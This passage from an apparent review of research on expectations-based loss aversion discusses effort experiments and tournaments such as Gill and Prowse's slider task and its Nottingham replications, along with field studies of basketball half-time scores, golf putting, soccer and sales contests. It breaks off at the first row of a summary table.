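The argument works better for the exchange experiments, in which Campos-Mercade and colleagues gave 1,024 people in Bonn an object and the option to swap it for another. Some knew they had an even chance of being forced to swap, whatever they chose. Loss-averse people should then be more willing to swap, since they already half expect to leave with the other object, and loss-tolerant people should be less willing. On average, the possibility of a forced swap made no difference, but it made loss-tolerant people less willing to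 swap and strongly loss-averse people more willing. A preregistered replication, whose participants are included in the 1,024, gave similar results.

Even here, the effect changed sign at a λ of about 1.5 rather than 1, so mildly loss-averse people responded in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Loss-averse people were also less willing to swap when no forced swap was possible. A model with choice-acclimating expectations doesn't predict this, but one in which people take their expectations as given can. Heffetz raises a similar issue for the zero-counting task, where participants could revise their plans at any moment and never committed in advance.

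How people form expectations affects how strictly an experiment can test the theory. Suppose a participant takes her expectation as given and also feels unplanned effort as a loss. With η = 1 and λ = 2, if she planned to stop below the fixed payment, she will do so as long as the effort cost of another table is between about 8 and 15 cents. Many plans meet this condition, and a higher fixed payment need not change her plan. The theory makes a definite prediction only if people choose the best of the plans they would carry out, or if their expectations adjust to their choices.

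### Pay that workers had named beforehand

All of these experiments used the odds to infer what people expected, whereas Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, asked people directly. They recruited 1,632 people in Great Britain through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and 1,561 of them completed the effort task. The task was to find particular emojis in a grid, which grew after each success while the pay per grid stayed the same. There were three sequences of grids, and workers could skip to the next one at any time.

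Adamo and Cantarella gave workers randomly varied information to influence what pay they expected, then set each worker's average pay around the amount she named. Pay varied randomly between sequences, so a worker could receive more than in the previous sequence but less than she had expected. This lets researchers distinguish a reference point based on expectations from one based on recent pay.

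Effort depended on how far pay was from the amount workers had said they expected, and their earnings in earlier sequences did not replace this reference point. Pay below the expected amount affected effort about twice as much as pay above it, as loss aversion predicts. Because the reference point stayed stable, it fits a prior expectation better than one that adjusts within minutes. However, stating an amount just before the task may have made it unusually salient, so people might hold less firmly to expectations they haven't been asked to state.

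Adamo and Cantarella also studied the same people's ordinary work on Prolific over one week. The workers reacted much less to unexpected changes in pay than they had in the experiment, and shortfalls had no stronger effect than gains. In the experiment, pay was on the screen throughout, whereas in ordinary work people had to keep track of it themselves. Workers who could accurately recall their earnings for the week responded to unexpected changes much as they did in the experiment. This suggests that a departure from expectations affects effort only if people notice it, although workers who keep careful track of their pay may also differ from the others in ways the study did not measure.

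## A laboratory tournament with observed rival effort

In the experiments on individual effort, participants worked alone, and their effort affected how much they earned but not whether they won anything. In a contest, a player's chance of winning depends on both her own effort and her rival's. Gill and Prowse used this to test how quickly expectations become reference points. In their tournament, one player saw her rival's score before she started working, so she knew whether she was likely to win.

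### Forty-eight sliders in two minutes

Gill and Prowse ran the tournament in Oxford in early 2009 with 120 students, none of whom studied economics or psychology as their main subject. Each participant saw a screen with 48 sliders, all set to 0, and had 120 seconds to drag as many as she could to exactly 50. Her score was the number of sliders at 50 when the time ran out. The task requires no prior knowledge and involves little luck, so Gill and Prowse treat the score as a measure of effort.

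Half of the participants were first movers for the whole session and half were second movers. After two practice rounds against a computer, they played ten rounds for money. In each round, the computer paired a first mover with a second mover and told both of them the prize, a random amount from £0.10 to £3.90. The first mover completed the task, and then the second mover did it with the first mover's score on her screen. A player's chance of winning, in percent, was 50 plus her own score minus her rival's. A second mover who scored 25 against a rival's 35, for example, had a 40 percent chance. Both players learned the result at the end of the round. No pair met twice, and the order of the pairings ensured that nobody's behaviour could influence a later partner even indirectly, so players had no reason to build a reputation.

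### Why the rival's score should not matter

With a £3.90 prize, one more slider is worth 3.9p to a second mover who cares only about money and effort, whatever the first mover scored, so her effort should not depend on that score. The same is true if she is loss-averse around a fixed reference point, such as a prior expectation. Gill and Prowse show that it is also true if she enjoys winning or dislikes earning less than her rival.

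The rival's score does matter if the second mover's expectation adjusts to her actual chance of winning. Suppose the prize is £3.90, her θ is 1.729 (Gill and Prowse's estimate of the average), and she has positioned 25 sliders. If her rival scored 0, she has a 75 percent chance of winning and another slider is worth about 7.3p. If her rival scored 40, her chance is 35 percent and another slider is worth 1.9p. A second mover who sees a low score is therefore more likely to win and has a stronger incentive to work. With a £0.10 prize, both values are below a fifth of a penny, so the response to the rival's score should be noticeable only when the prize is large.

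### What the second movers did

Second movers positioned about 22 sliders on average in the first round and nearly 27 in the last. Gill and Prowse related each second mover's score to the prize, the rival's score and the product of the two, and allowed for differences between people and between rounds. They left out one participant who never managed to position a slider.

The coefficient on the product of the prize and the rival's score is −0.049, with a standard error of 0.023, and the coefficient on the rival's score alone is 0.044 and not statistically significant. At a prize of £3.90, the combined effect of the rival's score is about −0.15, so 40 more sliders by the rival reduce the second mover's score by about six, or 24 percent of the average. At £2, the reduction is about two sliders, and for smaller prizes the effect is not significant. If the regression leaves out the prize altogether,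 the rival's score has a negative but insignificant effect.

These results fit the pattern the theory predicts, but the effect is modest. A difference of 40 sliders covers almost the whole range of scores. A more typical difference of ten sliders changes effort by about one and a half sliders at the highest prize and by about half a slider at the average prize.

Gill and Prowse also estimated the model by simulating second movers with different degrees of loss aversion and different effort costs. They looked for the values that best reproduced 38 features of the real data, such as the average score in each round and the correlation between the two players' scores. The mean θ is 1.729, with a standard error of 0.532 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.8. If η is between 0 and 1, the mean implies that losses weigh between 1.9 and 2.7 times as much as equal gains once the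 ordinary value of money is included, which is close to the usual estimates. People differ widely. About 17 percent are loss-tolerant, with a θ below zero, and 20 percent have a θ above 3.3.

The estimated model predicts a smaller response to the rival than the regression does. For a prize of £3.90, it predicts that when the rival completes 40 more sliders, effort falls by 2.5 sliders for a person with an average θ and by 5.1 for someone at the 80th percentile. Gill and Prowse explain that the model has to match many features of the data at once. One of these is the small response to the prize. In the regression, a second mover whose rival scored 25 completed only about 1.6 more sliders for £3.90 than for £0.10. If such a large increase in the prize hardly raises effort, loss aversion cannot reduce effort much by making the prize less attractive.

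Loss aversion also had little effect on earnings, costing the average second mover less than £0.01 over the whole experiment. But according to the model, she would have paid about £0.79 per round to be free of it. That is most of the roughly £1 she could expect to win per round, given an average prize of £2 and roughly even odds.

The 2012 article has the same estimates as the 2010 working paper. They are somewhat sensitive to the sample. Adding back the participant who positioned no sliders lowers the mean θ to 1.200, which is still significantly above zero.

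### Does the expectation follow her own effort?

A reference point fixed before the second mover saw her rival's score could not produce this discouragement effect. But the effect alone does not show that her expectation adjusts to her own effort. She might see a score of 35, conclude she will probably lose, and keep that expectation however hard she works. She would still have less incentive to work than someone who saw a score of 15, because winning matters less to a person who does not expect it.

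To distinguish the two cases, Gill and Prowse model the reference point as a weighted average of a player's expected payoff given the effort she actually chooses, with weight α, and her expected payoff given a fixed score of 25. The reference point adjusts fully to her own effort if α is 1, and only to her rival's if α is 0. Assuming that receiving more than expected gives no extra pleasure, they estimate α at 0.944 (standard error 0.236). If a pound above expectations instead gives extra pleasure equal to the value of the pound itself, the estimate is 0.986 (standard error 0.156). Both estimates are significantly above 0 and close to 1. Gill and Prowse conclude that the reference point adjusts almost instantly.

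This is much faster than Kőszegi and Rabin suggest, since they use the prior expectation when the outcome follows soon after the decision. It also contrasts with the stable reference points that Adamo and Cantarella found. The estimate of α is less secure than the discouragement effect, because a second mover reduces her effort against a high score whether α is 0 or 1. The two cases differ only in finer details of her behaviour, such as how strongly she responds to the prize, and what those details imply depends on the assumed shape of her effort costs.

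### Other explanations for easing off

Several other explanations predict the opposite of what second movers did. People who imitate their rivals or try to match them would work harder after seeing a high score. People who return favours would work less after seeing a low score, if they regarded the rival's low effort as a kindness.

Second movers might have eased off because they misunderstood the rule and thought extra effort was useless against a strong rival. To check this, Gill and Prowse gave 60 students at the University of Arizona the instructions and paid them for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Ninety percent answered every question correctly, and only one student thought an extra slider added less to the chance of winning when the rival's score was higher. These students were not the ones who had played the tournament, but their answers suggest the instructions were clear.

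Probability weighting could also discourage a second mover, but only when her chance of winning is above roughly 35 to 40 percent. Below that, it should make her work harder as her rival's score rises. Gill and Prowse found similar responses to high and low rival scores (p = 0.83). Adding regret to their model left the mean θ almost unchanged at 1.710.

The experiment cannot rule out that players compare the prize with what they deserve, because the deserved reward in Gill and Stone's theory equals the expected payoff in a fair contest like this one. Gill and Prowse accept in their 2010 working paper that their model can be reinterpreted this way. In the published article, they mention it more cautiously, as a possible part of the psychology behind disappointment aversion.

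The experiment also does not test whether salience matters, because the rival's score stayed on the second mover's screen throughout the task, where she could hardly overlook it.

### Replacing the rival with a number

Gächter, Huang and Sefton (2017), in *Disappointment Aversion and Social Comparisons in a Real-Effort Competition*, repeated the tournament with 540 students in Nottingham to test whether it matters that the rival is a person. In each of three waves, 60 pairs played the Oxford version, and another 60 students did the second mover's task alone. The solo players competed against a "given number", which they weren't told was a first mover's score from the paired treatment. The prizes and odds were the same.

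Gächter and colleagues expected the discouragement effect to be stronger against a human rival. Someone who minds falling behind a rival more than being ahead has more at stake when she has a rival to compare herself with. An effect based on what players deserve should presumably also weaken when nobody else has worked for the prize.

Neither version showed a discouragement effect. The table shows the estimated mean θ and the coefficient on the product of the prize and the rival's score, which the theory predicts to be negative. Standard errors are in brackets.

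| Experiment | Prize × score, human rival | Prize × score, given number | Mean θ, human rival | Mean θ, given number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | −0.049 (0.023) | – | 1.729 (0.532) | – |
| Nottingham, wave 1 | −0.016 (0.021) | 0.020 (0.023) | 0.458 (0.446) | 0.856 (1.198) |
| Nottingham, wave 2 | −0.006 (0.023) | 0.014 (0.019) | −0.591 (0.647) | −1.929 (0.490) |
| Nottingham, wave 3 | 0.044 (0.024) | 0.018 (0.021) | −0.124 (0.687) | −0.629 (0.493) |

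In the first wave, smaller monitors made the sliders shorter and harder to position, and scores were about four sliders lower than in Oxford. Gächter and colleagues corrected the slider length for the second wave. For the third, they also used the prizes drawn in Oxford, held every session at the same time of day and recruited only students with little experience of experiments. The third wave was the closest copy of the original, and its coefficient was almost as large as the one from Oxford but had the opposite sign.

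Gächter and colleagues pool the three waves and estimate a coefficient of 0.014 for human rivals, with a standard error of 0.012. This differs from the Oxford estimate by about 2.4 standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Players behaved practically the same against a person and against a number (p = 0.95). Since neither version produced discouragement, we cannot tell from this comparison whether the Oxford effect came from expectations or from a sense of what players deserved.

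The Nottingham students responded less to money than the Oxford students did. Each extra pound of prize raised first movers' scores by 0.67 sliders in Oxford but by only 0.23 to 0.28 in Nottingham, and second movers in Nottingham hardly responded to the prize. Gächter and colleagues suggest that this weaker response may explain why they found no discouragement.

A rough calculation supports them. In the earlier example with a £3.90 prize, raising the rival's score from 0 to 40 lowered the value of another slider by 5.4p. Adding £1 to the prize raises that value by 1p at even odds. At the rate Nottingham's first movers responded to the prize, a loss of 5.4p should reduce effort by only about 1.3 sliders, even if θ were as high as in Oxford. An effect that small could easily go undetected in a single wave.

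The slider task may be part of the problem. Participants had nothing else to do for two minutes, and Gill and Prowse's estimates imply that people prefer positioning a few sliders to sitting idle. If most participants work close to their limit, neither the prize nor the rival's score can change their effort much. Gächter and colleagues cite an experiment by Araujo and others in which pay had only a weak effect on slider scores, but they also mention studies that found a clearer response.

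The Nottingham results are therefore stronger evidence against a large discouragement effect in this task than against expectations-based loss aversion in general. Still, this design now gives the theory little support, because the three waves had three times as many second movers with human rivals as the original. As of late 2026, they appear to be the only direct replications of the tournament.

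### Starting with the prize

In *Property Rights and Loss Aversion in Contests*, Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam (2018) had pairs of players bid money in a lottery contest and varied which players owned a prize at the start. In the gain version, neither player had a prize and the winner received one. In the loss version, both started with a prize and the loser gave hers up. In the mixed version, only one player had a prize and the other could win it from her.

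In all three versions, the winner ends up with a prize and the loser without one. If equal players correctly expect an even chance of winning and their expectations adjust to their choices, each should bid a quarter of the prize's value, whoever owns it at the start. The prediction changes if ownership is salient enough to become the reference point, because losing a prize worth V then counts as a loss of λV. With λ = 2 and a prize worth 100, the model by Chowdhury and colleagues predicts bids of 25 in the gain version and 50 in the loss version. In the mixed version, it predicts that the owner bids about 44 and the challenger about 22.

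Bids were significantly higher in the loss version than in the gain version. The other differences were in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. Owners in the mixed version bid about as much as players in the loss version, and challengers bid about as much as players in the gain version.

Of these laboratory contests, this one comes closest to testing salience, since only the framing of the prize changed. The result is more consistent with a reference point based on what players have than with one based on correct expectations. It resembles the contest model by Krumer and colleagues, in which a salient reference point raises the stake of the player who has something to lose. However, the experimenters made ownership salient by giving people a prize, and did not test whether drawing attention to an expectation would have the same effect.

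### Measured loss aversion and spending

An earlier Nottingham experiment seems to point the other way. Kong (2008), in *Loss Aversion and Rent-Seeking*, measured people's loss aversion before they competed and found that the more loss-averse spent less. The experiment took place in 2005, in two sessions two days apart. In the first, 73 students answered 120 questions about whether they would sell or buy a coffee mug, a notebook and a box of chocolates at various prices. Kong divided the lowest price at which each student would sell an item by the highest price they would pay for it, and used the average of the three ratios as that student's λ.

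Kong excluded 13 students who gave inconsistent answers. The other 60 had a median ratio of 1.14. Kong split them at the median into a more loss-averse half, with a mean ratio of 1.52, and a less loss-averse half, with a mean ratio of 1.03. Each half then played in fixed groups of three for 30 rounds. In every round, each player received 300 talers, an experimental currency, and could buy lottery tickets at one taler each for a chance to win 200 talers.

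In the model Kong tested, the reference point is a player's wealth before she buys tickets. If she doesn't win, the money she spent is a loss, so a more loss-averse player buys fewer tickets. With three identical players, each should spend 400/[9 + 4(λ − 1)] talers. The table compares the predicted group totals with what the groups spent per round.

| | Less loss-averse groups | More loss-averse groups |
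|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 132 | 108 |
| Rounds 1–10 | 242 | 179 |
| Rounds 11–20 | 181 | 152 |
| Rounds 21–30 | 202 | 181 |

Both the more and the less loss-averse groups spent far more than predicted. The difference between them was statistically significant only in the first ten rounds (one-sided p = 0.021). In those rounds, nine of the ten less loss-averse groups spent more than the prize was worth, and they then cut back. Kong suggests that experience may weaken loss aversion, but overspending also gave these groups an obvious reason to cut back, whatever their λ.

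Another weakness of the comparison is that Kong sorted people by their answers and could not assign loss aversion at random. Students who asked high prices and offered low ones may also have been more careful with money in general. Chowdhury and colleagues note that a later experiment by Dutcher and others used the same measure of loss aversion and contradicted Kong's result.

Even if loss-averse players spent less, that would not be evidence for a reference point based on initial wealth, because loss aversion around choice-acclimating expectations also lowers spending among three identical players.

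Kong's result and the one by Chowdhury and colleagues are compatible if the players had different losses in mind. In Kong's model, the loss is the money a player spends on tickets, so loss aversion can lead her to buy fewer. In the model by Chowdhury and colleagues, a player's bid does not count as a loss, but losing a prize she already has does. A higher bid makes that less likely, so loss aversion can lead her to spend more.

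## Field evidence on contestants ahead and behind

Laboratory tournaments let researchers record effort directly, but the prizes are small and most players are students. Professional sport has high stakes, experienced players and public records of many thousands of matches. The best-known study of these records found an advantage for the player who is behind.

### Half-time in basketball

Berger and Pope analysed 18,060 National Basketball Association (NBA) games and 45,579 American college basketball games, using a regression discontinuity design with a tied half-time score as the cutoff. Over most of the range, two extra points at half-time were associated with a six to eight percentage point higher chance of winning. This pattern did not hold near a tie, where NBA home teams one point behind won 58.2 percent of their games and those one point ahead won 57.1 percent.

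The estimated jump in the NBA ranges from 5.8 percentage points, with a straight-line trend and no controls, to 8.0 percentage points, with a curved trend and controls for both teams' season records. This is about the same as the effect of two extra points at half-time, or half the home advantage. In college games, the jump was only 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and the estimate with the most controls was not statistically significant.

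Because basketball scores come in whole points, no margins fall between zero and one. The jump at zero is therefore partly an extrapolation and could depend on which curve the researcher fits. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised doubts about the method on his blog. Berger and Pope replied that the approach he had suggested gave similar results, and Gelman published their reply in *More on the question of whether it's better to be one point behind at halftime* (2009).

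Berger and Pope also looked for a jump at the breaks after the first and third quarters, and found none. They conclude that whole-number scoring doesn't create a jump by itself. The breaks between quarters are also much shorter than half-time, so players have less time to think about being behind, which would make salience part of the explanation. But the third-quarter result doesn't fit loss aversion well, because a team trailing with 12 minutes left is closer to defeat, so its deficit should feel more like a loss.

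To test whether being behind raises effort, Berger and Pope ran an experiment in which 111 participants alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys as fast as they could in two 30-second periods. A participant won $3 if her total beat that of someone who had played earlier. During the break, some participants learned that they were one point behind, some that they were one point ahead, and the rest received no information. Those who were behind sped up significantly more than either of the other groups. Those who were ahead did about as well as those who received no information, so a small lead did not reduce effort.

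Key presses are a fairly direct measure of effort, and the experiment involved no coaches or referees. Nobody asked the participants how likely they were to win, but a one-point difference should hardly have changed a realistic expectation. The result therefore fits a reference point based on the rival's score better than one based on correct expectations.

### Putting for par

Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer found a similar pattern in golf in 2011, with a goal as the reference point. The goal is par, the number of strokes an expert golfer should need for a hole. A player who holes a par putt avoids finishing the hole one stroke over par, and one who holes a birdie putt finishes one stroke under. Tournaments add up strokes over all the holes, so holing either putt saves one stroke. But if golfers measure from par, missing the par putt is a loss and holing the birdie putt is a gain. With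 η = 1 and λ = 2, holing the par putt is worth 3 units and holing the birdie putt is worth 2.

Pope and Schweitzer analyzed laser measurements of more than 2.5 million putts on the PGA Tour. Golfers holed birdie putts about two percentage points less often than comparable par putts. The gap was largest in the first round of a tournament. In later rounds, golfers know more about how their rivals are doing, so they may focus less on par and more on the leaderboard.

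These data record performance rather than effort. Golfers may concentrate harder on par putts, but they also seem to play birdie putts more cautiously and leave more of them short. The study did not measure expectations either. Because par is close to what professionals usually score, a golfer whose reference point is her expected score will often behave like one whose reference point is par. The two would differ most on easy holes, where the first golfer would expect a birdie and feel a par as a loss.

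### The same test in other leagues and sports

In *Does Losing Lead to Winning?* (2020, published in *Management Science* in 2023), Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder repeated the half-time test on 185,268 matches in four sports. They compared only teams close to a tie and used a method that corrects for curves in the trend. The table shows the effect of being slightly behind on a team's chance of winning, in percentage points.

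| Matches | Number | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA, 1993–2009 (original period) | 17,535 | 8.3 | 1.6 to 15.0 |
| NBA, other years from 1987 to 2018 | 17,001 | 0.9 | −5.6 to 7.4 |
| College basketball, 1999–2009 (original sample) | 40,216 | 2.1 | −2.4 to 6.7 |
| College basketball, 2009–2020 | 53,751 | −0.1 | −4.3 to 4.0 |
| Women's NBA | 4,499 | 6.0 | −8.4 to 20.4 |
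| Australian football | 21,567 | −2.3 | −7.0 to 2.5 |
| American football | 17,614 | −0.1 | −9.3 to 9.1 |
| Rugby | 13,085 | 3.6 | −4.2 to 11.4 |
| All matches | 185,268 | 1.2 | −0.8 to 3.3 |
| All except the two original samples | 127,517 | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |

Only the NBA sample from the original period shows a significant effect. Most of the other samples are too small to be conclusive alone, and several of their confidence intervals include effects as large as the one Berger and Pope reported. But if being behind added 5.8 points everywhere, there would be only a 1.7 percent chance of finding no significant effect in any of the ten new samples. The pooled estimate also rules out an average effect of that size.

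The evidence against an effect in the NBA is weaker. The estimates for the two periods are 8.3 and 0.9 points, but both are so imprecise that the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The estimate for all NBA games combined is 5.0 points and statistically significant (p = 0.023). However, half of those games come from the sample in which Berger and Pope first found the effect, so the combined estimate is not an independent test.

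Klein Teeselink and colleagues think the original result was most likely a coincidence. They also considered referee bias as a possible explanation. During the period covered by the original study, one NBA referee bet on games and sold tips to gamblers, and a separate study of the 2002–2008 seasons found that referees tended to favour teams that were behind. But it isn't clear why such a bias would produce a jump between teams one point behind and teams one point ahead at half-time.

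The laboratory result could still be right. In a later version of the key-pressing contest, people who were slightly behind also worked harder than those who were tied or far behind. Klein Teeselink and colleagues point out that these participants received feedback only once, whereas a basketball team can lose or regain the lead within seconds. Any extra motivation from the half-time score may fade before it affects the result. Professionals have also played hundreds of games, so a leading team can learn to expect and prepare for a strong start from its opponents.

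### Have leading teams adapted?

David Pipke's reply, *Sometimes Losing Leads to Winning* (30 September 2025), applies a similar regression discontinuity design to 546,628 professional games. He finds the half-time effect in American professional basketball in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and in leagues outside the United States long after the period that Berger and Pope studied. The effect has weakened in the modern NBA, and Pipke argues that this happened as leading teams changed their strategies and learned to counter the other side's extra motivation. His abstract gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether the effect in these other periods and leagues is as large as the one Berger and Pope found.

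If the effect appears in several unconnected leagues and decades, it is less likely to be a coincidence. But with so many leagues and periods to compare, some will show an effect by chance, so the evidence is strongest for periods that a researcher picked before looking at the results.

The claim about adaptation needs separate evidence, because it can reconcile loss aversion with results in which trailing teams don't win more often. Measuring what players do on the court would help. *Loss aversion and high stakes*, by Easton and Pinder, describes a 2017 study by Goldman and Rao, who used cameras that recorded each NBA player's position every 40 milliseconds. They found loss-averse behaviour by individual players in the 2014–15 season, more strongly in home teams. Klein Teeselink and colleagues found no significant effect on winning in the later period they studied, which includes that season.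 Players may therefore still try harder when they are behind, even if it no longer wins them more games.

### Favourites and underdogs who trail

Unlike the half-time studies discussed so far, Easton and Pinder separated teams that expected to win from teams that expected to lose, using pregame betting odds for 15,511 NBA games between 2007 and 2019. Trailing underdogs are the more informative case because they have the stronger incentive to exert effort only if players' reference point is the score rather than their expectations.

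Easton and Pinder calculated how often a team should win, rather than looking for a jump at zero. They based the calculation on the team's half-time lead, the points such teams usually gain in the second half, and the typical random variation in that gain, which is a little under ten points. A home team that is level at half-time, for example, can expect to gain nearly two points and should win about 57 percent of the time.

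| Favourite's deficit at half-time | Games | Won | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 564 | 61.0% | 59.9% |
| 2 points | 561 | 61.9% | 56.5% |
| 3 points | 534 | 58.1% | 53.2% |
| 4 points | 475 | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| 5 points | 415 | 51.8% | 47.0% |
| 6 points | 423 | 47.0% | 44.1% |
| 7 points | 326 | 48.5% | 41.4% |

Favourites won more often than predicted when trailing by any margin from one to seven points, and the difference was statistically significant at two, three, five and seven. Easton and Pinder found no such effect for underdogs. They attribute the contrast to higher stakes for favourites, assuming that losing matters more to a team expected to win, as it does in the prior-expectation formula.

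The contrast between favourites and underdogs is less sharp than the significance tests suggest. Across deficits of one to four points, favourites won on average about 3.7 percentage points more often than predicted, and underdogs about 1.0 percentage point more often. This difference suggests that expectations matter, but it could still be due to chance. A similar problem affects Easton and Pinder's conclusion that only home teams benefit from being behind. In the period that Berger and Pope studied, away teams one point behind won 43.6 percent of their games against a prediction of 40.2 percent, a difference that only just misses significance. In the full sample of 68,380 games since 1946, however, close deficits helped home teams but not away teams.

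The results for favourites are also weak evidence about how fast expectations adjust. A favourite trailing by two points is still more likely than not to win, so it has the stronger incentive even if players have updated their expectations. At a deficit of five or seven points, the favourite's predicted chance of winning is below one half, so updated expectations would give the leaders the stronger incentive. The favourites' good results at those deficits are consistent with players still holding their pre-game expectations at half-time.

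A simpler explanation, with no sudden change in motivation, is also possible. *Scoring dynamics across professional team sports* (2013) found that NBA leads of any size tend to shrink, which does not happen in American football or ice hockey. Leading players may coast, or coaches may rest their best players when the lead allows it. Easton and Pinder allow for the average change in the score during the second half, but if strong teams recover from deficits in a way those averages don't capture, the recovery would look like extra effort. They also found no clear pattern in college basketball.

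### Why a lead can raise effort without loss aversion

When the Freakonomics blog reported Berger and Pope's findings, the economist Lionel Page pointed to his own study of tennis. Freakonomics noted that his study used a similar approach and reached a different conclusion. In tennis, winning tends to lead to more winning. Standard preferences also predict this pattern in a contest with several stages, so it does not have to come from a fear of losing the lead.

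Suppose two equally able players compete for a prize worth 1 in a best-of-three match. Each set is a lottery contest, and neither player is loss-averse. If they reach a third set, it decides the match, so each puts in 0.25 units of effort and wins half the time. Each gains 0.25 on average after subtracting her effort.

Both players can work out their stakes in the second set. The leader gets the prize if she wins and still has a third set worth 0.25 if she loses, so her stake is 0.75. Her opponent can only win a place in that third set, so the opponent's stake is 0.25. The leader therefore puts in about 0.141 units of effort and the opponent 0.047, and the leader wins the second set 75 percent of the time. Economists call this strategic momentum. Winning also spares the leader the effort of a third set, while the opponent would still have to play one after winning.

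Klein Teeselink and colleagues cite evidence of this kind of discouragement from laboratory contests, tennis and political campaigns. To control for differences in ability, researchers have studied tennis players who were evenly matched according to the betting odds, or matches whose first set ended in a close tie-break. Gauriot and Page went further and used points in which the ball landed very near a line, where chance largely determines the winner.

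These methods don't separate strategic momentum from loss aversion, because a player whose expectation adjusts after the first set also has a stronger incentive when she leads. A third set provides a better test of lingering expectations. Once the score is one set all, standard preferences predict equal effort, whoever won the first set. But if the winner of the first set still compares the outcome with what she expected when she was ahead, she should work harder. Malueg and Yates (2010) found that, among evenly matched players, the winner of the first set tended to win the second, but the two players did about equally well in the third. Both standard preferences and an expectation that adjusts quickly fit this result.

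This is much less of a problem in basketball because points add up over the whole game. An extra point in the second half raises a team's chance of winning by about four percentage points whether it trails by one or leads by one at half-time. Under standard preferences, teams slightly behind and slightly ahead should therefore exert almost the same effort, and a real jump in effort between them would be hard to explain without some psychological effect.

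### Substitutes who protect a lead

*Intermediate Information, Loss Aversion, and Effort* (Schneemann and Deutscher, 2017) gives more direct evidence on effort by comparing how hard substitutes in the Bundesliga, Germany's top soccer league, worked in different match situations. Players ran hardest when their team was one goal ahead and reduced their effort when it was behind. When the match was practically decided, players on both sides eased off. Inequality between the teams before kick-off had only a weak effect.

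Schneemann and Deutscher interpret this as loss aversion, in which leaders see the current result as something they could lose. If players used a tied score as their reference point, as Berger and Pope suggest, those one goal behind should have worked hardest. The drop in effort in one-sided matches is less informative, because extra running can hardly change the result.

The league's points system could explain part of the pattern. A win earns three points and a draw one. Late in a match, a team that leads by one goal would lose two points by conceding, but a team that trails by one goal would gain only one point by equalising. The leaders therefore have more points at stake, even without loss aversion. Standard preferences less easily explain why players ran harder with a one-goal lead than in a tied match, where a team would gain two points by scoring and lose one by conceding.

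Tactics also affect how much players run. Coaches tend to bring on different kinds of players when they are protecting a lead, and a team without the ball has to chase it. Running is a more direct measure of effort than winning, but it depends partly on a player's role. A test of expectations would also need to compare favourites and underdogs at the same score, because a favourite who leads by one goal is roughly where she expected to be, while an underdog with the same lead is doing much better than expected.

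### Contestants who have lost the lead

Gutierrez, Obloj and Frank, in *Better to have led and lost than never to have led*, compared contestants who were behind but had led earlier with others in a similar position who had never led. If the current score is people's only reference point, the two groups should work equally hard. Standard preferences also predict equal effort, because a past lead changes neither the prize nor the chance of winning it.

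The first dataset comes from a business simulation in which 295 student teams ran virtual companies, usually for seven rounds over two days. Teams spent about 86 minutes on each round. Former leaders spent over three minutes longer than comparable teams and were 16 percent more likely to work through their break. Time is a useful measure because it does not depend on whether the extra work improved results.

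The second dataset covers 164 branches of a European retail bank during a two-month sales contest. The bank ranked branches every day by the number of loans they had sold to new customers, relative to each branch's earlier sales. The winners received a week's holiday. Branches that had fallen out of a winning position sold 14 percent more per day than similarly placed branches that had never held one.

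Sales could recover after a bad spell for reasons unrelated to motivation. Gutierrez and colleagues could check this because the bank had split the branches into four groups with one, two, three or four prizes. Falling from third place meant losing a winning position in a group with three prizes, but not in a group with two. Only branches that had held a winning position sold more afterwards. In the two months before the contest, branches that would have counted as former leaders under its rules showed no such increase.

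Some of the extra sales replaced other work. In the contest, a small loan to a new customer counted as much as a large one, and loans to existing customers did not count at all. Gutierrez and colleagues found that former leaders sold more small loans to new customers but fewer loans to existing customers. A researcher who saw only the contest results would therefore overestimate how much total effort rose.

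Loss aversion explains these results if former leaders still think of a winning position as theirs. Suppose two branches each have a 30 percent chance of a prize, but the former leader still judges the outcome against the 60 percent chance it had a week ago. With η = 1 and λ = 2, winning rather than losing is worth 2.6 times the prize to the former leader and 2.3 times the prize to the other branch, a difference of about 13 percent. The extra effort seemed to fade with time, as it would if expectations adjust gradually, although the estimates for recent and older leaders overlap. This adjustment takes days, whereas Gill and Prowse estimated that it was almost immediate in their laboratory tournament.

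Gutierrez and colleagues offer a second explanation that doesn't involve loss aversion. Leading may convince people that they can win, and they may not lower their estimate of their chances enough when they fall behind. They would then work harder because the goal seems more attainable. Neither dataset records what the contestants expected, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart. Gutierrez and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't prove that losing the lead caused the extra effort.

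### Other reactions to disappointment

People who fall short of their expectations may also become reckless or give up. Bartling, Brandes and Schunk, in *Expectations as Reference Points*, studied more than 8,200 soccer matches from 12 seasons each of the Bundesliga and the English Premier League. They measured expectations by pre-match betting odds. If a favourite and an underdog are drawing after an hour, only the favourite is behind expectations.

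When a team was behind expectations, its players received more cards for breaking the rules and its coach made more attacking substitutions. An earlier version of the study tracked cards minute by minute and controlled for the state of the match, so the difference in cards does not just reflect the score. This is some of the clearest field evidence that expectations serve as a reference point in competition.

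It is less clear what this evidence shows about effort. A player may earn a card because she is trying harder to win the ball or is frustrated. An attacking substitution is a strategic choice and can be a sensible risk for a team that needs a goal. However, Bartling and colleagues found that both reactions worsened the team's expected result. They conclude that players and coaches were not simply responding rationally to incentives that penalise favourites for falling behind.

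Cermak's *Loss Aversion and Decision Making under Increased Choice* finds that when decision-makers in professional football had more options, those who were doing worse than expected used the extra options more often, with significantly worse results. Gutierrez and colleagues cite a study by Boyle and Shapira of champions' tournaments on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which found that contestants who were ahead took excessive risks.

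Backus, Blake, Masterov and Tadelis (2022) found that new eBay bidders who lost an auction were more likely to quit the site if they had spent longer as the highest bidder. Leading for longer presumably made them more confident of winning and therefore more disappointed when they lost. The researchers inferred bidders' expectations from their time in the lead rather than asking about them.

This is compatible with the finding that former leaders work harder, because the students and bank branches could still win when they increased their effort, whereas the eBay bidders had already lost their auctions. Those bidders could avoid another disappointment by not bidding again. A loss-averse underdog faces the same choice before entering a contest. Expectations can therefore make people work harder while they still have a chance, and make them less willing to compete again after they have lost.

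The table shows what each of these studies recorded and how it dealt with expectations.

| Study | What it recorded | Reference point | Measure of expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and Pope, basketball | Games won | Rival's score | None |
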